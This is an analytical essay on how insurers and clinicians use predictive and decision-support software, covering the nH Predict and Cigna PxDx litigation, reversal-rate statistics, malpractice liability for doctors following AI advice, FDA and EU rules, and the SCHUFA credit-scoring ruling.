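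naviHealth's prediction tool is called nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what it estimates, including the length of the stay, the function the patient may regain and the help the patient will need afterwards.

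According to the memorandum, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed doctor. Only a medical director can deny care, by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth states that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they do this. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth.

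Even on this account, the prediction influences when someone asks whether the patient should leave. A patient reviewed on day 14 may lose coverage a week earlier than one reviewed on day 21, even if the same doctor applies the same criteria to both.

Predicting how long a patient will stay in a nursing home is also different from judging how long they should stay. The physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer told STAT, as quoted by Futurism, that "length of stay is not some biological variable," and pointed out that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A tool that learns from their records could predict departures perfectly and still underestimate how much care people need. Its predictions could even appear to improve with use, because if reviewers end coverage close to the predicted date, many patients will leave then.

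### A target of one per cent

STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman obtained internal naviHealth documents. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One employee, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork, so her case does not show that missing the target alone would have led to her firing.

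A 1% margin leaves little room for a patient who recovers slowly. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 850 days in total, and the company applies the target to that total. A 3% margin allows her about 25 extra days, while a 1% margin allows eight and a half, so a single patient who needs nine extra days would put her over the limit unless others left earlier than predicted.

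UnitedHealth has consistently replied that the tool does not make decisions. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) quotes a spokesman who called it "a guide" for informing providers and families about the care a patient may need. He said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the paragraph that alleges the 1% target and the discipline, but does not specify which parts are false.

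### Able to evaluate, unable to override

Even if UnitedHealth is right that a doctor signs every denial, the prediction could still determine the outcome of most cases. For example, a patient may reach her predicted discharge date but still be unable to climb the stairs to her apartment. Her coordinator knows this from working directly with her and the facility, but the prediction may not account for it. The coordinator can approve another week. But if STAT's account is right, every extra day counts against the coordinator, and approving too many may get her fired.

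The coordinator can avoid this by referring the case to a medical director. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), those doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time. When that happens, the coordinator has passed on a decision she was qualified to make, the doctor has adopted the prediction, and the outcome is unchanged even though two clinicians handled the case.

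Unlike the benefits clerk, who had a working override button but couldn't tell when to use it, the coordinator can tell, but her employer penalises her for acting on what she knows. She is in a similar position to the clerk whose manager threatened to fire her, except that nobody has to threaten the coordinator over any particular patient.

Insurers have legitimate reasons to monitor reviewers. Some stays last longer than they need to, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. A manager might reasonably look into why one coordinator's patients stay twice as long as everyone else's. But a target tied to the prediction penalises justified and unjustified extensions equally, so it discourages both. To catch only the unjustified ones, an insurer could have a second clinician examine a random sample of extensions.

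Ross and Herman found some direct evidence that a medical director used the prediction. The algorithm had predicted that a patient named Walter would stay 16.6 days. Her records show that a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before payment was denied. Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case does not establish what happened to UnitedHealth's patients. The citation also does not prove that the doctor would have decided differently without the prediction, but it does show that the prediction could appear in a doctor's reasons for ending coverage as well as in a coordinator's calendar.

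### *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

Two families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, and more patients joined later. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth agrees that it covered his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July but not afterwards. It denies the complaint's allegation that it ignored a physical therapist's notes describing his weakness. According to the complaint, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

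In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Patients must normally complete Medicare's appeals process before they sue. Tunheim waived that requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

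Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim reasoned that the court could read those documents to decide whether the company had kept that promise, without ruling on what Medicare should have covered.

The surviving claims therefore depend on who made the decisions, not on whether the decisions were medically correct. In principle, the plaintiffs could win even if every denial was justified. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) proposes a matching measure of damages, the extra amount that members paid for plans that promised decisions by clinicians. The court has not said whether the insurer would have kept that promise if a doctor signed each denial but routinely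 adopted the algorithm's prediction.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help answer this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It may withhold the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines the tool is based on.

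The personnel records may be more useful than the code would have been for understanding whether coordinators could override the tool. The code could explain how the tool arrived at 16.6 days, but only records of staff evaluations could show what happened to a coordinator who approved 25 days.

Elkins expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Her order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much each contributed.

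UnitedHealth got until 29 April to produce the documents, a month after the original deadline. On 1 September, Elkins allowed it to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs' deadline for naming their experts moved to 14 October. Georgetown Law's list of the major filings up to 18 September 2026 shows no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action and no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

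### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The complaint's best-known claim is that UnitedHealth knew its AI model had a "90% error rate". The figure comes from a later paragraph, which alleges that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. The paragraph makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

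The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. If both figures were right despite this, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 denials.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. That is about 1,200 appeals and at least 960 reversals for every 10,000 denials.

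Suppose for simplicity that exactly 960 succeed and that appeals always reach the right answer. At least 9.6% of the denials were then wrong. If every denial that nobody appealed was wrong too, the share would be 97.6%. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because it depends on who appeals. Two very different insurers could produce the same results:

| For every 10,000 denials | Insurer A | Insurer B |
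|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 960 (48%) | 960 (11%) |
| Correct denials | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 240 (3%) | 240 (24%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

At insurer A, patients with good cases are much more likely to appeal, perhaps because their doctors encourage them. At insurer B, the people with the best cases are often too ill or confused to appeal, which is what the complaint alleges UnitedHealth relied on. In general, if *e* is the share of denials that are wrong, and patients appeal a share *w* of the wrong ones and a share *c* of the correct ones, the reversal rate is

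ew / [ew + (1 − e)c].

This equals *e* only when *w* and *c* are the same, and there is little reason to expect them to be.

Appeal decisions can also be wrong. A reversal may rest on records that the first reviewer never saw, and the complaint alleges that UnitedHealth often concedes or defaults when a case reaches a judge. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right either. Lokken lost several appeals. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won an appeal on 27 September 2023 but lost one against a later denial on 10 October, although she still could not walk, according to the complaint.

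Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be the model's error rate. Suppose an insurer reviewed 100,000 requests, correctly approved 90,000 and denied 10,000, 9,000 of them wrongly. Then 90% of its denials would be wrong, but only 9% of its decisions. nH Predict produces a number of days, so measuring its errors would require comparing that number with how long patients needed to stay.

The reversal rate is still a useful warning. When most re-examined denials turn out to be wrong, an insurer should examine a random sample of the rest. The inspector general of the US health department published a study of this kind in 2022. It reviewed 250 requests for advance approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. UnitedHealth was not yet using nH Predict that week, so the result is not evidence about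 the tool. But it shows that the error rate across all denials can be measured, and that it can be far below the reversal rate on appeal. In *Lokken*, independent doctors could review a sample of denials in the same way, including ones nobody appealed.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at another insurer, Cigna. The software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay to have it used for. When they did not match, it put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

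The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have taken at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, that it did not use AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay for the treatment. Matching codes may be accurate enough that a doctor who read every file would change few decisions. But if doctors have nothing to add, an insurer has no reason to present the denial as a doctor's decision.

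The Cigna doctors and the naviHealth coordinators had opposite problems. A Cigna doctor had the training to judge whether a test was necessary and the authority to pay for it, but spent too little time on the claim to learn anything about the patient. The naviHealth coordinator knew the patient, but her employer discouraged her from acting on what she knew. Another ten minutes per case would have helped the doctor but changed little for the coordinator while the target remained in place.

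Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) sets a schedule for arguing whether the case can be a class action, with the last filing due on 24 February 2027.

### Does a law requiring a clinician help?

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tools must not base their conclusions solely on data about groups of patients or "supplant" clinicians' decisions, and regulators may inspect them.

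The clinician requirement alone would probably change little, because California already required a licensed clinician to make medical-necessity denials before SB 1120. Cigna's denials had a doctor's signature, and UnitedHealth maintains that a doctor makes each of its denials. The duty to consider the individual patient is more demanding, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly satisfy it. Regulators can check compliance fairly easily when a system records how long each review took. It is much harder to detect a doctor who reads the whole file and then follows the prediction because the company expects it.

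SB 1120 probably doesn't protect patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. But the federal rules for these plans are similar. Since January 2024, a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise has had to review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. The agency that runs Medicare has also told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending post-acute care. The insurer must first look at the patient's condition.

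Other states word their rules differently. Texas prohibits using automated systems to make these denials "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. If STAT's account is correct, Arizona's rule comes closest to describing what went wrong at naviHealth, but a regulator would still need evidence of how independent the director's judgment was.

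These laws restrict denials but let insurers automate approvals. This makes sense if a wrong denial may send a frail person home too early, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. In principle, the laws also give patients someone to question. Kell alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had made it, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her.

A law meant to protect clinicians' judgment would also have to cover their working conditions. It could forbid insurers to evaluate reviewers by how closely they follow a prediction, and require insurers to report how often reviewers depart from it and the proportion of wrong denials found in an independent sample. If reviewers rarely departed from the prediction and many of the sampled denials were wrong, regulators would have good reason to ask for the staff targets. SB 1120 gives regulators access to the algorithm, but they could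 not have learned from it that a coordinator could lose her job for disagreeing with it.

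## Who is liable when a doctor follows advice she cannot check

The coordinators at naviHealth risked their jobs if they departed too often from the algorithm's predictions. A doctor who uses AI to treat patients risks being sued if a patient is injured, whether she followed the AI's advice or rejected it.

Suppose an oncologist is treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The usual dose of the chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks. The hospital's AI system reads the patient's file and recommends 4,500 mg, five times as much, without giving any reasons the oncologist could test. The oncologist chooses a dose, and the patient gets worse. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen discussed a case like this in a 2019 article on doctors' liability, and several experiments have used it since.

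### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove negligence. She must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. In an American civil court, she has to show that each of these is more likely than not. A doctor clearly owes her own patients a duty of care, so the parties mostly argue about breach and causation.

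A doctor breaches her duty if her treatment falls below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. American courts traditionally set that standard by customary practice, which expert witnesses described. Some courts now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, so a jury can find that a common practice was careless. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence under either test, because patients can die even when their care is excellent.

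The oncologist's legal position under the traditional rule depends on what she did and on whether the advice was right:

| | The advice was right for this patient | The advice was wrong for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it and gives 4,500 mg | The patient does well and has no injury to sue over | The overdose injures the patient, and the doctor is probably liable because she departed from standard care |
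| She rejects it and gives 900 mg | The patient does worse than she could have, but the doctor is probably not liable because she gave standard care | The patient avoids an overdose and has no injury to sue over |

A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore give the usual dose whatever the AI recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price, Gerke and Cohen's conclusion that the legally "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". They recognized that this would waste much of the AI's value, because an AI that is better than doctors will sometimes disagree with them.

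Suppose an AI system recommends a high dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the recommendation overdoses 20 patients, while one who always rejects it gives 80 patients too little, though few of those 80 could win a lawsuit.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the advice is right. Let *F* be the chance that a court finds the doctor liable after she follows harmful advice, and *R* the chance that it does so after she rejects good advice. Following is legally safer when

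(1 − q)F < qR.

If *R* is zero, this is never true, however accurate the system is. If courts treated the two mistakes alike, so that *F* equalled *R*, following would be safer whenever the advice was right more than half the time. That would also be best for patients if both mistakes did equal harm, but a fivefold overdose might kill someone, so a careful oncologist would want *q* to be much higher than one half. To estimate *q*, she needs results from testing the system on patients like hers, because she cannot judge it from the recommendation alone.

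### Why rejecting the advice has become less safe

The 2019 analysis left open the possibility that following AI would become part of the standard of care. A doctor who gave the usual dose could then be negligent for ignoring the AI's better recommendation. Medical Economics (2025) reports that courts can now consider evidence-based guidelines even where most doctors have not adopted them. The law professor David Simon told the magazine that AI would probably change the standard gradually and in certain subspecialties first.

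*Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which one can reasonably expect doctors to consider what an AI can do. On this account, the technology must first be validated, established, accessible and integrated into clinical work. A good average score would not be enough. This is sensible, because a reasonable doctor can act only on what she can understand. Even if a system outperforms oncologists overall, an oncologist may have no way of knowing whether it works for a patient with a particular medical history.

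Until the standard settles, a doctor can be at risk whether she follows a recommendation or rejects it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that she may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. It supports Sokol's advice, in a professional-ethics article, that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that "the system produced it" is not a good enough reason.

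That advice works well for a doctor who can evaluate the output. She might write that she rejected the dose because the patient's kidneys were failing. The oncologist who cannot check the dose can write only that it was unusual, or that the system has a good track record. Those may be sensible reasons, but neither requires her to judge whether this dose suits this patient.

Courts have had little chance to settle who is liable. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, had received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Michelle Mello and a co-author had earlier analysed more than 800 cases to predict how courts would treat AI, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*. Those cases also covered conventional software and fields outside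 medicine.

### How mock jurors judge the oncologist

Researchers have also put hypothetical cases to ordinary people, who decide many US malpractice cases as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case, in which the AI recommended either 900 mg or 4,500 mg and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

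Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they recruited in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Higher ratings mean that people found the decision more reasonable:

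| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

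(The paper prints the 6.07 as "60.07", but its other statistics confirm the lower number.)

In the first experiment, people found accepting the unusual dose slightly more reasonable than rejecting it. Rejecting it did not protect the doctor, although it would have if the law worked as the 2019 article described and jurors agreed with it.

We can use the ratings to estimate how much following the AI and giving standard care each mattered. A doctor who accepts standard advice does both, while one who rejects it does neither. In the 2020 sample, their ratings differed by 1.90 points, which is the sum of the two effects. A doctor given unusual advice can do only one or the other, so the 0.54-point difference between accepting and rejecting it is the effect of following the AI minus the effect of giving standard care. Following the AI therefore added about 1.2 points and giving standard care about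 0.7.

The same calculation for the later American sample gives about 0.4 and 0.3. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the four ratings did stay in the same order, but both effects were less than half as large. German adults were the only group for whom standard care mattered more than following the AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the unusual dose, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent in all three groups. They counted differences of up to half a standard deviation, roughly 0.7 or 0.8 points on this scale, as equivalent. A smaller difference could still matter to a doctor in a close case.

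The participants' ratings also differ from verdicts because the participants did not deliberate or hear expert witnesses, and most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them. Both experiments used the same story about one drug. Neither varied whether the doctor could check the advice, so they cannot show whether jurors would be more lenient with a doctor who could not.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

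A radiologist can at least look at the scan, so jurors may be less forgiving when she misses something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

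In the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's correct finding gave jurors a reason to think she should have avoided it.

Jurors hear about a radiologist's disagreement with an AI only after it has turned out badly. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but nobody sues over the 90 false alarms. If she dismisses a flag on a real bleed, jurors who aren't told the AI's error rate may think she ignored a reliable warning.

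Information about errors did help the radiologist in one comparison. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of its "normal" results that are wrong) reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Participants may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see. Bernstein suggests that people become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI once they learn that it makes mistakes, but that cannot directly explain this result because the radiologist had agreed with the AI.

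*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up that tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that the radiologist had missed the bleed even though the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version she read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it both before and after. After one reading, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

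The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which did not help physicians catch a failing AI's errors in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital could therefore adopt it and lose fewer lawsuits without making patients any safer. The hospital would also pay for an extra reading of every scan, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the problem as well.

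Radiologists could also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI more often. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing have become too serious. If radiologists did agree more often, patients would undergo more unnecessary tests, and radiologists would become a weaker check on the AI.

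### When the FDA expects a doctor to be able to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and for some software the doctor's ability to check the advice determines whether it counts as one. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from 29 January, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

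- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

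For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. Doctors should be able to see whether the data represent their patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing information.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the suggestions. It still fails the FDA's test because the doctor cannot tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether its training data included enough women like her patient, or which factors most influenced the result.

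The oncologist's system would fail for similar reasons and would count as a device. The FDA could then require the maker to show evidence before selling it. This is reasonable, since someone else should examine a system if its users can't. But to sell most AI devices in America, makers need only show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Even after a review, the oncologist still cannot check the dose the system recommends.

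Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA previously dealt with urgency under the third condition and still has not explained which decisions are "time critical". The FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

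The main weakness of the independent-review test is that software can provide all the recommended information and still leave doctors unable to catch its mistakes. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability. A good test would give doctors some wrong recommendations, with the software's explanations, and count how many they reject. Without such a test, a developer could publish long explanations, avoid regulation as a device, and later argue that the doctor should have found the error.

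### Suing the maker or the hospital in the United States

Suppose investigators find that the oncologist's patient had weak kidneys and that the dosing system's training data included few such patients. The maker could have discovered the gap in the data more easily than the oncologist.

American product liability law generally makes the seller of a defective product strictly liable, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. The patient could argue that the maker should have trained the system on a wider range of patients, or at least warned doctors that it had not.

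Courts have often been reluctant to apply these rules to medical software. They have tended to treat it as a service that supports a doctor, who makes the final decision. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and devices also generally fulfil their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who can then weigh the risks for each patient.

The doctrine makes sense when the doctor can use the warning. If the maker had told the oncologist that nobody had tested the system on patients with weak kidneys, she could have ignored its advice for this patient. A warning that "recommendations may be incorrect" would not have helped her identify the bad one. Treating her as an adequate safeguard would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over. In the Florida Tesla case, the jury assigned a third of the fault to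 the manufacturer even though the driver could have looked at the road. The oncologist would have a better excuse than he did, because she had no similar way to check the advice.

FDA review does not usually protect the maker from such a lawsuit. The FDA clears most AI devices on the grounds that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and in 1996 the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared this way. In 2008, the Court held that full premarket approval does largely protect makers from state-law claims that a device is unsafe.

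The patient could also sue the hospital. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes such a claim harder. The hospital may also have been negligent itself. Courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and a patient could argue that hospitals should examine AI systems with similar care. Few hospitals have the expertise to work out how an opaque model reaches its recommendations, but hospitals could compare its past recommendations with their own patients' outcomes.

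### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a patient injured by an older system will have to rely on the earlier rules. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, explain how it makes some claims easier to prove:

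- If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the disclosure of relevant evidence.
- A court may presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.
- If the patient has established a defect that typically causes her kind of injury, a court may presume that it did so in her case.

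In the dosing case, the patient could ask for the maker's test results for people with weak kidneys. If the maker refused, it might have to prove that its system was sound. In an ordinary claim, the patient would have to find the flaw in a model that her doctor couldn't inspect.

The directive still covers only defective products, and a wrong recommendation does not prove a defect. A dosing system could be safer than any oncologist and still recommend the wrong dose for a few patients. In practice, some of those patients might fall into a responsibility gap, with no claim against the maker because the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and no claim against the doctor because she acted reasonably.

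The directive also doesn't cover careless use, such as a hospital installing a non-defective system without training its staff or checking that it works on local patients. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume a causal link between a breach of duty and the AI's output. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who blame a hospital or doctor therefore still depend on national negligence law, which varies between countries.

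### Making the party that could find the fault pay

Many reform proposals start from the idea that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

Suppose the maker could test the dosing system on patients with weak kidneys for $200,000. Without the test, the system will injure one in every 1,000 of its 10,000 patients, at a cost of $1 million each. The expected loss is $10 million, so the maker should pay for the test. The oncologist could not run the test herself, and if 100 hospitals each ran it at the same price, they would spend $20 million, more than the injuries would cost.

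Other faults are easier for a hospital to find than for the developer. If the hospital's records give patients' weights in pounds and the software expects kilograms, the developer may never learn about it. Madeira and colleagues therefore propose *shared liability*, which divides responsibility according to each party's control and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, testing and foreseeable misuse. Hospitals would answer for choosing, testing and monitoring the system and for training staff. Doctors would answer for clinical judgment about the individual patient.

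Dividing liability this way matches responsibility to what each party can do, so the oncologist would not be liable for missing a flaw in the training data. But the patient may have to sue three parties that blame one another and hold most of the evidence. A court could let her collect the full amount from any party at fault and leave the parties to divide the cost afterwards. A hospital with a small share of the fault could then have to pay a bankrupt maker's share.

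Making the *maker strictly liable* for harmful errors, even those not caused by a defect, would be simpler for patients. The maker sees results from many hospitals, can improve the product, and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. It would also have a reason to withdraw the system where it performs badly. The strongest objection is that makers do not control how hospitals use their products. A hospital that never has to pay may neglect training, and a doctor may have less reason to question a strange dose. Small companies might leave the market, and patients would lose any benefits of their products. Large suppliers might also pass the cost back to hospitals through their contracts, which would undo much of the reform unless the law prohibited it.

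*Insurance* can ensure that money is available whichever party is liable. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Accepting liability is a useful sign of the company's confidence, because it loses money if its product is unsafe. Insurers could also compare claims from many hospitals and charge more for systems with poor records, but with so few claims so far, they have little data for setting prices. Insurance pays only when someone is liable, unless the policy or the law compensates patients without requiring fault.

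Shifting liability can also change who is willing to use the technology. Suppose a hospital has 100 injuries a year and pays for 30 of them. An AI system would reduce the total to 60, but new rules would make the hospital pay for 40. Patients would suffer fewer injuries, but the hospital would pay for ten more than before, giving it a financial reason to reject the system. The maker or an insurer could remove that reason by agreeing to cover at least ten of the hospital's 40 claims.

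## When the law counts a decision as human

Malpractice law compensates patients after an injury. European data protection law gives people rights over the decision, but some of the strongest rights apply only when a machine made the decision alone. An organisation can therefore avoid certain duties by showing that a person decided.

The German credit agency SCHUFA tried to do this. It sells banks and other businesses scores that predict whether someone will repay a loan. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

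The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

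SCHUFA's defence fits this wording quite well, because a score is not a refusal and the lender's staff could have ignored it. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

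The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this explanation, and the bank generally could not provide it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

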